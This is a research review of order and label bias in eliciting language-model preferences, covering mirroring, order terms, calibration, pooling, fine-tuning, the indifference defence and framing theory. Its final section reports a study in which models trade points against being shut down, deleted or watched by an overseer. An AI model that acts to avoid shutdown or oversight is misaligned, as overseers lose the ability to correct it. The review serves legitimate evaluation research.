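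An order term also works without a utility formula. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank items from pairwise wins, gives each item a score, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one item beats the other. Cai and colleagues add an order term b for each judge:

log-odds that item i beats item j = s_i − s_j + b, if i comes first

log-odds that item i beats item j = s_i − s_j − b, if i comes second

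The data can separate the premium b from the scores only if order varies independently of content. Suppose every menu lists a safe portfolio first and a risky one second. A one-logit premium for first place would then produce exactly the same answers as raising every safe portfolio's score by half a logit and lowering every risky one's by half a logit. Collecting more answers from these menus would not help.

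Showing at least one pair in both orders is enough to separate the premium from the preferences, provided that the comparisons link all the items. Cai and colleagues show that a single order per pair can also be enough if the comparisons form a suitable loop. Suppose X is always shown before Y, Y before Z and X before Z, and the gaps in favour of the first item are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.7. The sum of the first two gaps includes the premium twice, while the third gap includes it once, so the premium is 1.5 + 1.2 − 1.7 = 1.0. This estimate depends heavily on the statistical model being right, because any real inconsistency between the three preferences would be counted as premium.

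The method was tested on more than 410,000 judgments by 21 language models, with every comparison made in both orders. To imitate a badly balanced study, the data were limited to five judges that were sensitive to order, with only 5% of comparisons swapped. A statistical model that ignored order and the judges' identities became markedly worse at predicting human preferences, while the versions with an order term remained stable.

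An order term can't remove a bias that stays with an option when its position changes. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, consider judges that favor elaborate answers. If each answer exists in only one version, a bonus for elaboration can't be distinguished from higher quality. In 48 sets of real judgments, changing the assumed size of the bonus made no difference to how well the statistical model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A portfolio study would have the same problem if an attractive wording always accompanied the same portfolio. The remedy is to present the same content with and without that wording, as with paraphrased placebos.

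### Subtracting an offset measured elsewhere

The next group of methods measures the premium on one set of prompts and removes it from another. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced an early version, contextual calibration, in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3 a prompt containing one negative and one positive film review, each with its label, followed by "N/A" in place of the review to be classified. An unbiased model should have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

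The correction divides each label's probability by the probability it received for the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the empty input scores 61.8% positive and a real review scores 60%, the review's corrected score is (0.600/0.618) / (0.600/0.618 + 0.400/0.382), or 48%, which changes its label from positive to negative. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts 0.48 from the gap between positive and negative for every review. In practice, the correction used the average probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", a masking symbol and an empty string.

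The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It works if the bias is a simple shift that is the same for an empty input as for a real one, and Zhao and colleagues found that this typically holds within a prompt. They also stressed that the shift depends on the examples, their order and the format, so the experimenter has to measure it again for each prompt. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) follows this advice by using a separate empty input for each order of the labels.

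Later work found cases where an empty input isn't neutral. One task in *Batch Calibration* (2023) asks whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in place of both, the model leaned towards yes, probably because the two texts matched. Part of the measured "bias" was a reasonable response to the input. Placebo menus carry a similar risk, because their options also match.

*Learning from Emptiness* (2026) comes closer to a placebo. It corrects a small model that sorts search results by replacing the passages with identical filler and measuring which positions the model still favours. The choice of filler can determine whether the correction helps or hurts. The fixed phrase "This is a placeholder" improved the ranking score on all five test sets, while a copy of a real passage improved it on four but lowered it on the fifth, from 54.6 to 53.0.

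PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues introduced with their 2023 study of multiple-choice exams, measures the bias on real questions instead. It works in four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and show each one in every rotation, so that each answer appears once under each letter.
2. For each question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every letter has then carried every answer once, so the contents cancel and the remaining differences belong to the letters.
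3. Convert these averages into probabilities, and average those over the sampled questions to get a general prior for the letters.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

With two options, the second step is the same calculation that gives the premium in a mirrored pair. PriDe in effect mirrors a few menus and assumes the rest have the same premium. For 1,000 four-option questions, it needs 1,150 queries, while full rotation would need 4,000.

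Zheng and colleagues found that the prior was stable whether they estimated it from 2% or 20% of the questions. It also transferred between school subjects, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. Full rotation, which averages probabilities across orders, also changed confident answers and made the model's probabilities much flatter. They suggest that rotation acts like a panel of experts, but averaging would flatten the probabilities anyway.

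A later evaluation by Ok and colleagues is less favourable to PriDe. It measured how often a model changes its answer when the options are reordered separately from how strongly those changes favour particular letters. Where PriDe lowered the overall bias score, it did so mainly by making the remaining changes less lopsided. A model can therefore score well after PriDe while many of its individual answers still depend on the order.

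Another mistake is to use the model's overall answer shares as the prior. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) found that, on questions about images, these shares had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.86 with correctness, and dividing by them reduced the number of correct answers by up to 15. In a portfolio study that listed the safer option as A more often than not, the overall share of As would also partly reflect the model's preference for the safer option, and the correction would remove that part of the preference.

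Estimating the premium from placebos avoids that mistake because their options don't differ, but the premium may be a different size on other menus. Qwen 3 14B has a premium of about 7.7 logits on placebos and 1.4 on ordinary menus. If it prefers the portfolio labeled A by 4 logits on an ordinary menu, the measured gap is 5.4. Subtracting the placebo premium of 7.7 leaves −2.3, which wrongly implies that the model prefers the other portfolio. For Gemma 2 9B, whose premium is smaller on placebos than on ordinary menus, the correction would remove too little.

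Before subtracting a placebo offset, an experimenter should mirror a sample of the real menus and compare the premium measured there with the placebo premium. If the two differ, the premium from the mirrored sample is the better one to subtract.

### Randomising and pooling

A study can also leave the premium in each answer and balance it out in the total. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) reports on experiments by Brucks and Toubia, who asked models which of two sets of items was more similar to a third. Over 64,800 trials, the models chose the first option 64.29% of the time. When the researchers combined answers from prompts with different orders, labels and wordings, the figure was 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama. Telling the models that order didn't matter did not significantly reduce the bias.

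The return to 50% shows only that the design was balanced. A model that always picks the first line would produce the same result, so it doesn't show that the researchers have recovered the models' preferences.

Pooling answers has the same effect as averaging probabilities, so it makes every preference look weaker by an amount that depends on the premium. If two models both prefer a portfolio by 0.6 logits, but one has no premium and the other has a premium of 5 logits, their pooled shares will be 64.6% and 50.4%, and the second model will look almost indifferent. Differences in pooled shares between models therefore partly reflect differences in their premiums.

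Pooled shares also hide how much a single decision depends on the order of the options. In the mirroring example, an investor who asks once gets the favoured portfolio 88% of the time if it is option A and 31% if it is option B. The pooled figure of 59.5% is correct for an investor whose options arrive in random order.

When a model is in use, a possible remedy is to present the options in several orders and take a vote, but this can add a lot of computation for little gain. Khan and L tried it with Laya, weighting each vote by the model's confidence. Accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for a single answer, and voting took 4.1 times as much computation.

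Pooling is enough when a study needs only the direction of an average preference. An experimenter who records the order with each answer can improve on pooling by fitting an order term to the same data.

### Training the premium away

The remaining approach changes the model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk, using a loss function that training tries to make as small as possible. Its main term penalises the difference between the model's gap on a menu and the gap implied by the target utility formula. Two more terms deal with the premium:

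placebo term = penalty(gap on a placebo menu)

mirror term = penalty(gap + mirrored gap)

The penalty is half the square of its input up to one logit and grows linearly after that, so that a few large gaps don't dominate the training. The placebo term pushes the gap between identical options to zero. The mirror term penalises the sum of the two gaps in a mirrored pair, which pushes them to equal sizes with opposite signs, such as +0.6 and −0.6. The gaps of +2.0 and +0.8 in the earlier example sum to 2.8, which gives a penalty of 2.3. Scoring all portfolios equally would satisfy both terms, but the main term penalises that.

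Training the original model to be almost neutral about risk raised its reflexivity index from 0.836 to 0.994, while training it to be more risk-averse instead raised the index to 0.987. Converted into logits, the typical placebo gap fell from 0.33 to about 0.01 in the near-neutral model and 0.03 in the more risk-averse one.

It is hard to say how much the two extra terms contributed. An earlier training objective, which focused on matching the target gaps, had already reached 0.997 for the more risk-averse model. It reached only 0.606 for the nearly neutral one, but when Buchanan and Foster changed the objective, they also changed the scale of the targets and enlarged the training set. One small drawback of the new objective is that it raised the share of circular rankings in the more risk-averse model from almost none to five of 120.

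After this training, placebo menus are no longer an independent test. A high reflexivity index shows that the model learned what the placebo term trained it to do, perhaps only for menus in the training format. Mirrored menus have the same weakness, since the training used them too. A more independent test would change the wording, use new labels, print B above A, or use a different kind of choice.

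Training also can't correct an estimate of the original model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster deliberately replaced the model's risk attitude, and even training aimed only at consistency could change the preferences along with the premium.

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer the same question with its options in several orders. The model earns one reward for correct answers and another for choosing the same content each time. They compare each answer's total reward with the average over all orders, so the model gains little from doing well in only one. They object that methods such as PriDe adjust only the surface probabilities and leave the cause in place. That is a good reason to train a model before deploying it, but a weaker objection when the aim is to measure the model as it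 is. A choice between risk and return also has no correct answer to reward, and with the consistency reward alone, a model could score perfectly by always taking the higher return.

Shuffling the options during training is simpler. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 questions and then tested how often reordering the options changed its answer.

| Version of Laya | Questions whose answer changed |
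|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned without shuffling | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffling | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuned with a parallel layout | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement from 25.8% to 7.2% came from the additional training, and only the last 4.2 points came from shuffling. The training likely helped by making the model better at the questions, with accuracy rising from 69% to 86%, so that it faced fewer close decisions.

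The parallel layout, which treats every option as starting at the same point, also stops the part of the model that processes the text from comparing options with each other. It removed nearly all the order effects, and accuracy was about the same as with shuffling (86.0% against 86.3%). It requires new training and access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on closed models.

Scoring each option in a separate prompt also guarantees that order has no effect, but the model no longer compares the options. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* reports that separate scoring changed 28% of a model's answers on satellite images and reduced its accuracy on annual crops from 55% to 23%. For preferences, separate scores might measure something different from a choice between two options.

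### Assumptions and warning signs

| Method | Assumption | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | The premium is the same in both orders of a menu | Part of the premium enters the content signal | Corrected gaps for three options don't add up |
| Order term | Order varies independently of content, and one premium fits all menus | The model counts premium as preference, or the reverse | Estimates change when the experimenter selects different menus |
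| Subtracting an offset | The premium is the same where it is measured and where it is removed | The correction is too large or too small | Mirrored menus still show a premium after the correction |
| Pooling | Every option appears in every place equally often | Preferences shrink towards an even split | The model often picks the same slot in both orders |
| Training | What the model learns carries over to new menus | The premium disappears only in the training format | The premium returns with new labels or wording |

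## Whether favouring a label is a way of expressing indifference

Researchers who use mirrored menus and order terms treat the premium as an error to remove. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it more charitably in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which estimates the utilities of more than 30 language models from choices between pairs of outcomes. Some models chose the same letter even when the two outcomes were swapped, and in an appendix they argue that this is how a model represents indifference. A model with no preference that must answer A or B might settle on one letter as a placeholder, much as a person might always say A.

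### The evidence for the defence

Mazeika and colleagues' simplest example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o took the car when the sum was $1,000. When it was $3,000, GPT-4o answered A in both orders, and when it was $10,000, it took the money in both orders. They conclude that GPT-4o has real preferences at $1,000 and $10,000 and uses the letter A to express indifference in between.

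They also sampled five pairs on which GPT-4o had no confident preference, and five on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had none. On these close choices, each model tended to favour the same label from pair to pair rather than split its answers evenly. GPT-4o often leaned towards A, and Claude leaned strongly towards B.

Averaging the answers from the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which a random utility model treats as indifference. Across a wide range of language models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. This is the main statistical evidence Mazeika and colleagues give for their view, and they call it strong.

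The better fit after averaging across orders seems to be weak evidence of indifference, because averaging would improve the fit for almost any kind of order effect. A utility model with no order term can't represent a habit of answering A, so the habit shows up as noise or as a preference for whatever was listed under A. A fairer comparison would fit a model with an order term to the unaveraged answers.

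The car example has a similar weakness. Suppose GPT-4o adds a fixed bonus of one logit to A. It will answer A both times if its preference between the car and the money is smaller than one logit, and follow its preference otherwise. It could therefore prefer the car to $3,000 by half a logit and still answer A both times.

Critics objected that the order of the options often predicted an answer better than the options did, and some took this as a sign that the preferences were weak. One critic reran a question on GPT-4o mini about saving a stranger's life or receiving $30. With the money listed as B, the model gave B a probability of 68%. With the life listed as B, it gave B more than 99.99%. Under the defence, this counts as a tie because the model favours B in both orders. But if we take the second figure as 99.999%, the model favours saving the life by 5.4 logits, which is hidden by a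 bias of 6.1 logits towards B. The evidence is shaky, because the critic got different probabilities on later calls and Mazeika couldn't reproduce the preference for the money, but it shows how a model can choose the same label in both orders and still strongly prefer one option.

A later study, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), casts doubt on how much the averaging can correct. It tests the assumption, made by Mazeika and colleagues among others, that a model has one ranking and that its contradictions are random noise around it. Most random utility models in common use imply that if a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. The study reports violations of this rule that remain after controlling for the order of the options, their labels and the system prompt. So even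 if every order effect reflected indifference, other inconsistencies would still need an explanation.

### Picking without preferring

In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew a distinction between choosing and picking that helps the defence. As Sunstein explains it in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take, and we pick when we are indifferent and have no reason to take one thing over another. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take only one sweet from a bowl of identical-looking sweets, and would rather have one than none. Leibniz held that there can be no choice between things that are absolutely indifferent, but the guest can still pick a sweet.

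A placebo menu is a picking situation by design. Its labels all refer to the same portfolio, so a model that always answers A doesn't necessarily value one option more than another. Buchanan and Foster's benchmark of an even split follows from their random utility model, but picking doesn't require an even split. Drawing lots is one way to handle a tie, but Stone distinguishes it from picking in *The Concept of Picking*, and argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification.

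The defence therefore holds for exact duplicates, where a low reflexivity score doesn't prove that the model has an irrational preference. It is weaker when the options differ, because picking explains a leaning towards a label only where the model has no preference between the options. If the letter also shifts the model's scores when one portfolio is clearly better, picking doesn't explain that shift.

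### What people do with identical options

People also pick in regular ways. *Nudge to nobesity II* (Dayan and Bar-Hillel, 2011) reviews the main experiments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed people a row of four pairs of stockings without telling them that the pairs were identical, and people chose the right-most pair far more often than the others. Christenfeld (1995) found that people preferred the middle option when choosing among identical goods or stalls in a public bathroom. Among routes with the same length and number of turns, they preferred the one whose first turn came latest.

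Position also affects human choices between things that differ. Koppell and Steen (2004) studied elections that rotated the order of names between precincts, and found that candidates received a larger share of the vote where they were listed first. Dayan gave 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria menu and asked them to choose a dish from each category. Dishes that were in the middle of their category in some versions and at an end in others received 56% of their orders when they were at an end. In a Tel Aviv café that alternated two menus over 30 days, the figure was 55%.

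These results support the claim that regularly favouring one of several identical things is normal. But we can't use them to predict choices on a placebo menu, because a list of two has no middle, and even in longer lists people favour the middle in some tasks and the ends in others. The experiments on people also mostly measure how a group's choices are distributed, whereas a placebo experiment gives one model 170 menus. A group can show only a mild leaning even if each member has a strong habit, as long as the habits differ.

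The elections and restaurant menus also weaken the defence's analogy. They show that position can sway people choosing between different things, so an order effect in a person isn't always a sign of indifference either.

### Why close choices don't distinguish the explanations

In the swap test, position mostly decided the close choices. This pattern fits the defence, since a model should be nearly indifferent in close choices, but a constant bias would also produce it.

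A constant bias adds the same premium, in logits, to the favoured slot whatever the options are, whereas a tie-breaking habit adds a large premium when the options are equal and a smaller one as they diverge. In the invented example below, both kinds of model have a premium of 2 logits at an exact tie. In the other rows, the better option is listed first, as A.

| Content signal, in logits | Gaps with a constant bias | Gaps with a tie-breaking habit | Does the slot decide? |
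|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 and +2.0 | +2.0 and +2.0 | Yes |
| 1 | +3.0 and +1.0 | +2.2 and +0.2 | Yes |
| 4 | +6.0 and −2.0 | +4.1 and −3.9 | No |

An experimenter who records only the more likely letter would see no difference between these models, but the logits distinguish them. The premium, which is half the sum of the two gaps, stays at 2 logits for the model with a constant bias and falls from 2 to 1.2 and then to 0.1 for the model with a tie-breaking habit.

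Without a measurement of this kind, which gives evidence of indifference independent of the order effect, the defence risks becoming circular. In the shopping experiment by Buecheler and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B mostly chose by slot, even when the price gap was large. If choosing by slot means indifference, this model is indifferent to paying far more for the same thing. A defender could accept that conclusion, but then every order effect would count as indifference and no result could contradict the theory.

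### How the premium changes as the options diverge

The published portfolio results allow a rough version of the logit test. The premium on placebo menus is nearly six times the average on ordinary menus for Qwen 3 14B, about eight times for Ministral 3 8B and 16 times for Qwen 3 8B. A tie-breaking habit would produce this difference, but a constant bias would not. The premium is also smaller on ordinary menus for both Llama models and Gemma 4. For Gemma 2, it is nearly twice as large on ordinary menus as on placebos, which is the opposite of what tie-breaking would produce.

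These ratios exaggerate the fall for any model whose leaning changes direction between menus, as Qwen 3 8B's does. The premium on placebos might also be large because the description is repeated rather than because the options are tied.

Comparing two sets of ordinary menus avoids the problem of repetition. The options tend to be closer on Buchanan and Foster's random menus than on the ones they chose for statistical efficiency, so a tie-breaking habit should produce a larger premium on the random menus. Qwen 3 14B weakly fits this prediction, with an average premium of 1.60 logits on random menus and 1.38 on efficient ones. For Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 70B, the average premium is slightly larger on the efficient menus, by about 0.03 logits or less. These two models may have a small constant bias on ordinary menus and a separate, larger response to duplicates.

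The most relevant figure in the paper is how much the average premium varied with the difficulty of the random menus, but Buchanan and Foster did not publish the direction of the change. Gemma 2's premium varied a lot, and it could have shrunk as choices got easier, as tie-breaking predicts, or grown. Llama 3.1 70B's premium barely varied, which looks like a constant bias.

The same explanation therefore probably doesn't hold for every model. Tie-breaking is plausible for Qwen 3 14B, but on the available evidence, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 70B don't behave as it predicts.

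### When a model may declare a tie

If a repeated letter stands for "these are equal", a model should use that answer when the prompt offers it. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested this with four judges and two prompt layouts, which makes eight settings. The results for GPT-5-mini, with the article printed before the summaries, were:

| Result across the two orders | Forced choice | With an "Equal" option |
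|---|---|---|
| Same summary both times | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Same slot both times | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| "Equal" in one order only | Not possible | 26.4% |
| "Equal" in both orders | Not possible | 12.6% |

The share of pairs decided by the slot fell by more than half, which supports the defence. But the share with a consistent winner also fell by a third, and because those pairs were more common at the start, they account for most of the new "Equal" answers on balance. Two-thirds of the pairs that received an "Equal" did so in only one order. A judge that had been using the slot to report ties should have answered "Equal" in both orders for most of these pairs.

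The highest rate of "Equal" in both orders in any setting was this 12.6%, although the slot had decided 24% to 53% of pairs under forced choice. DeepSeek V3.1 is the clearest exception to the defence. With the article first, it used "Equal" on one of 1,200 pairs, yet adding "Equal" as an option raised the share decided by the slot from 53.2% to 69.8%. The lack of another way to report a tie can't explain its reliance on position.

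The favoured slot also depended on the layout. DeepSeek mostly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when the article came after them. In seven of the eight settings, the favoured slot was the one next to the article. This pattern suggests that proximity to the article affects how the judges process the summaries, although a placeholder could in principle change with the layout too.

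The defence is better supported when the judges write an analysis first. In another version of the test, they assessed qualities such as fluency and informativeness separately. With a written analysis but no "Equal" option, the judges chose by slot in 27% to 63% of comparisons. Adding the option reduced this to between 2% and 10%, and the judges answered "Equal" in both orders for 51% to 67%. They can therefore report ties consistently under some conditions. But "Equal" again also replaced many consistent verdicts. For GPT-4o mini with the summaries first, the share of comparisons with a consistent winner fell from 36.8% to 8.9%.

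Pairs of summaries that the judge called "Equal" in both orders were modestly more alike, by 0.38 standard deviations on a standard measure of textual similarity, than pairs on which it chose the same summary or the same slot both times. When the judge had to choose a winner, pairs decided by the slot were only 0.11 standard deviations more alike than pairs with a consistent winner. If choosing by slot were a substitute for "Equal", we would expect the two differences to be closer. This evidence is indirect, because similarly worded summaries can differ in quality.

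A forced choice often hides the absence of a clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" when asking about their preferences, and the models used one of the two in 48.2% to 100% of cases. But Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "Depends", which may mean that it needs more information rather than that the options are equally good. A tendency to choose the option in a particular position could hide either kind of answer.

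Favouring a label can also hide a preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B chose between its own product descriptions and others. It preferred its own in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders. Position decided 72% of the pairs. These are all ties if choosing by position expresses indifference, but if the model has a constant position bias, many of them contain the same preference in a weaker form. We can't tell which is correct from the answers alone.

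### An experiment that could decide

A better test would use an open-weight model and a series of menus that starts with exact duplicates. One portfolio could stay at a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, while the other has the same standard deviation but a return that rises to 8.1%, 8.5%, 9%, 10% and higher. The experimenter would show each menu in both orders and plot the premium against the content signal. A constant bias would give a flat line, while a tie-breaking habit would give a peak at zero that falls away on both sides. Testing a paraphrased duplicate would show whether the peak comes from the tie or from the repeated wording.

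The steps need to suit the model. Buchanan and Foster estimate that raising the return from 8% to 8.5% moves Gemma 4's logit gap by about 0.7, so its ladder needs small steps near the start. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate that raising the return from 2% to 18% at the same risk moves the gap by only about half a logit. Its ladder would have to vary the risk as well, or the options would stay close to a tie.

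Indifference also needs a separate measurement. The experimenter could rerun the same menus with an added "Equal" option and check whether the menus where the model chooses "Equal" in both orders are the ones with a content signal near zero and a large premium.

Another check would be to tell the model how to answer when it is indifferent. One prompt could say, "If you are indifferent, answer B", and another could name A. A model that detects ties and then picks a letter should switch letters between the two prompts on the duplicates and keep its other choices. If the instruction moves the logit gap by the same amount on every menu, the model is probably responding to the mention of a letter and not to the tie.

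This experiment would be much harder with models that output only their answers, because the peak could be too high to measure by counting answers.

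## What the results allow one to say about underlying utilities

The match between softmax and the random utility model holds for any logits, even those of an untrained network, so it isn't evidence that a language model has preferences. The proof by Buchanan and Foster also covers only one prompt at a time. It treats the scores the model gives A and B on one menu as utilities, but the next menu may produce unrelated scores. Some textbook axioms therefore hold automatically within a single menu. For example, three scores can't form a circular ranking, because they are numbers.

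The claim that a model has utilities is testable if it means that scores from different prompts reflect one fixed value for each portfolio. Placebo menus test the part of this claim about labels and positions, and most models fail. For those models, the raw logit reflects the portfolio together with its letter and line. It may still contain a value for the portfolio itself, but showing that requires other tests.

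In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on medical decisions. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated how heavily each model weighed false alarms, missed cases and deferrals, and checked whether its decisions were the best ones given those weights and its stated probabilities. They also used the weights to predict how decisions would change when a prompt supplied better probabilities or different weights. Many models were fairly consistent, but they had trouble describing their own weights or adopting ones a user specified.

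### Ranking clearly different options

The best-supported claim about the portfolio models is that they rank options sensibly when the difference is clear. In the monotonicity test, one portfolio has both a higher return and a lower risk. A model passes if it gives that portfolio the higher probability after mirroring removes the premium. All twelve models scored 1.000.

The test is easy to pass, though. A model only has to give the better portfolio a probability of 51%. A model that chose by returns alone would get a perfect score, as would one that chose by risk alone, so the test doesn't show that a model weighs one against the other.

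The transitivity test is more demanding. If a model prefers X to Y and Y to Z in separate menus, it should also prefer X to Z. Four models always did, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Random preferences would score about 0.5. Haiku may be more consistent than its score suggests, because Buchanan and Foster estimated its preferences from 25 answers per prompt, and chance can reverse a close comparison.

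All twelve models also scored 1.000 on continuity, which tests whether a preference changes direction somewhere as one portfolio gradually improves. This test is hard to fail because it uses only paths that start below a reference portfolio and end above it in the model's own ranking.

### How strong the preferences are

The strength of a preference is less secure than its direction. To test it, Buchanan and Foster add a third portfolio, C, that is worse than both A and B in return and risk. If A and B have fixed values, adding C shouldn't change the log-odds between them. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The index for it has the same form as the reflexivity index:

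I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the log-odds gap between A and B when C joins the menu.

In a study of people, a change in the odds might come from the random part of their choices, because random influences on similar options can be correlated. A language model's choices are random only through independent draws, so a change in the odds means that the scores have changed.

The scores range from 0.122 to 0.920. The last two columns below are approximate because they come from a separate calculation, which converts the published averages into logits and divides them by kappa.

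| Model | Independence index | Shift, in logits | Shift, in utility points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |

For Gemma 4, a shift of 2.73 logits turns an even split into 94 to 6. But Gemma 4 responds so strongly to return and risk that the shift is equivalent to only 1.8 points of return, the smallest in the table. Llama 3.1 8B has the best index but the second-largest shift in utility points. A model can score well on this index, as on the reflexivity index, because it responds weakly to everything.

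Across the twelve models, the placebo and independence scores correlate only weakly, at about 0.24, so a placebo result can't replace a test with a third option. Buchanan and Foster report that the two scores "covary strongly", and suggest that sensitivity to position also makes the odds likely to shift when options are added, but their table gives little support for this. Gemma 2 has the second-best placebo score but one of the worst independence scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 0.000 on placebos and 0.802 on independence.

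The estimated strength also depends on which menus the experimenter uses. One utility point is worth 7% to 47% more logits on randomly drawn menus than on the menus chosen for statistical efficiency. The number of logits per point is therefore an average over a set of menus, not a constant of the model.

### Risk aversion changes with the wording

Risk aversion (β in the utility formula) holds up much better when the menus change. Switching to random menus moves the estimate by 12% at most. Changing the wording of the prompt can move it much further:

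| Model | Original wording | Compact | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Llama 3.1 8B's β implies the return at which it would value a portfolio with a 30% standard deviation the same as one with an 8% return and a 10% standard deviation. That return is 17.5% under the original wording, 13.3% with neutral synonyms and 8.1% under the compact wording. Between the original and compact wordings, the model goes from the second most risk-averse of the seven to almost indifferent to risk.

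All the estimates are positive, so the finding that these models are risk-averse still holds, though only barely for Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the aversion and the ranking of the models are much less certain. Asking for reasoning before the answer also lowers β for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 and raises it for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B.

Position bias can't easily explain these changes, because mirroring had already removed the premium from every estimate. Placebo scores didn't predict the changes either. Llama 3.1 8B has the best placebo score under all three wordings but by far the least stable risk aversion. Gemma 4 has the worst placebo score, but its highest and lowest estimates differ by only 13%.

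### Why a perfect placebo score isn't enough

A model that answered at random, whatever the menu, would have a reflexivity index of 1 if we knew its probabilities exactly. It would also score 1 on independence, since nothing would change those probabilities. It would fail only a test like monotonicity, because it would choose the better portfolio no more often than the worse one.

Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to this of the tested models. Suppose it chooses between the 8% portfolio above and one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30%. Its estimates imply that it picks the safer one 54% of the time under the original wording and 48% under the compact one. Its preference reverses, but it is too weak under either wording for us to infer much about what the model values.

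A strong and consistent preference can still come from the way the prompt is framed. The portfolio prompt asks about "your annual financial portfolio", and a model might answer as a typical investor in its training text would. Another prompt could lead it to answer just as consistently as a different kind of investor. Placebo menus can't detect this because both options appear in the same frame.

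We also can't tell from coherent choices where a preference came from. The economists Buchanan and Foster trained the nearly risk-neutral version of Llama 3.1 8B in only about two and a half hours, and its estimated β on new menus was 0.000087, close to their target of 0.0001. It behaves far more like a textbook investor than the original model did, but they chose its attitude to risk.

### When frame-dependent choices reveal a preference

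When Buchanan and Foster explain why they mirror their menus, they cite a 2008 theory of choice with frames by the economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein. A frame is an observable feature of the presentation, such as the order of a list, that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but may still affect the choice. Standard theory describes what someone chooses from a set of options, and Salant and Rubinstein extend this to what they choose from the set under each frame.

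If a model picks X over Y under every frame, we can say it prefers X. If X wins under some frames and Y under others, the choices don't rank the pair. Salant and Rubinstein asked when a single ranking could explain all the choices combined this way. A complete ranking has to treat the unranked pairs as ties, so if the frame decides between X and Y and between Y and Z, it must also decide between X and Z.

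Even a simple label bonus can break this rule. Suppose a model values X at 0 logits, Y at 0.6 and Z at 1.2, and adds one logit to whichever option is listed as A. At a temperature of zero, it answers A in both orders when choosing between X and Y or between Y and Z. Between X and Z, the difference of 1.2 outweighs the bonus, so it picks Z in both orders. The model has fixed utilities by construction, but from its choices we can recover only an incomplete ranking, with Z above X.

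Mirrored logits would recover all three values, but only if we assume that the frame adds the same bonus to the score in both orders.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a frame. Letters and positions clearly do. Original versus compact wording should too, and if it does, Llama 3.1 8B has no recoverable preference between the 8% and 12% portfolios. But telling the model that the investor retires next year gives it a reason to choose differently, so a changed answer wouldn't be a framing effect. Many prompts fall between these cases, and more placebo menus wouldn't settle how to classify them.

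### When the label is also the payoff

Some studies can't separate the label from the option. In the game in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. It is told in the prompt to maximise its points, but choosing 3 also brings a penalty, such as being shut down, deleted or watched by a human overseer. The penalty's severity ranges from 0 (no penalty) to 10. In one version, choosing 2 instead brings free time. Eight models faced six such scenarios, with 50 answers at each level of severity.

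Mikaelson and colleagues found what they call meaningful preference coherence in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and no detectable trade-off in 26. They conclude that current models lack unified preference structures.

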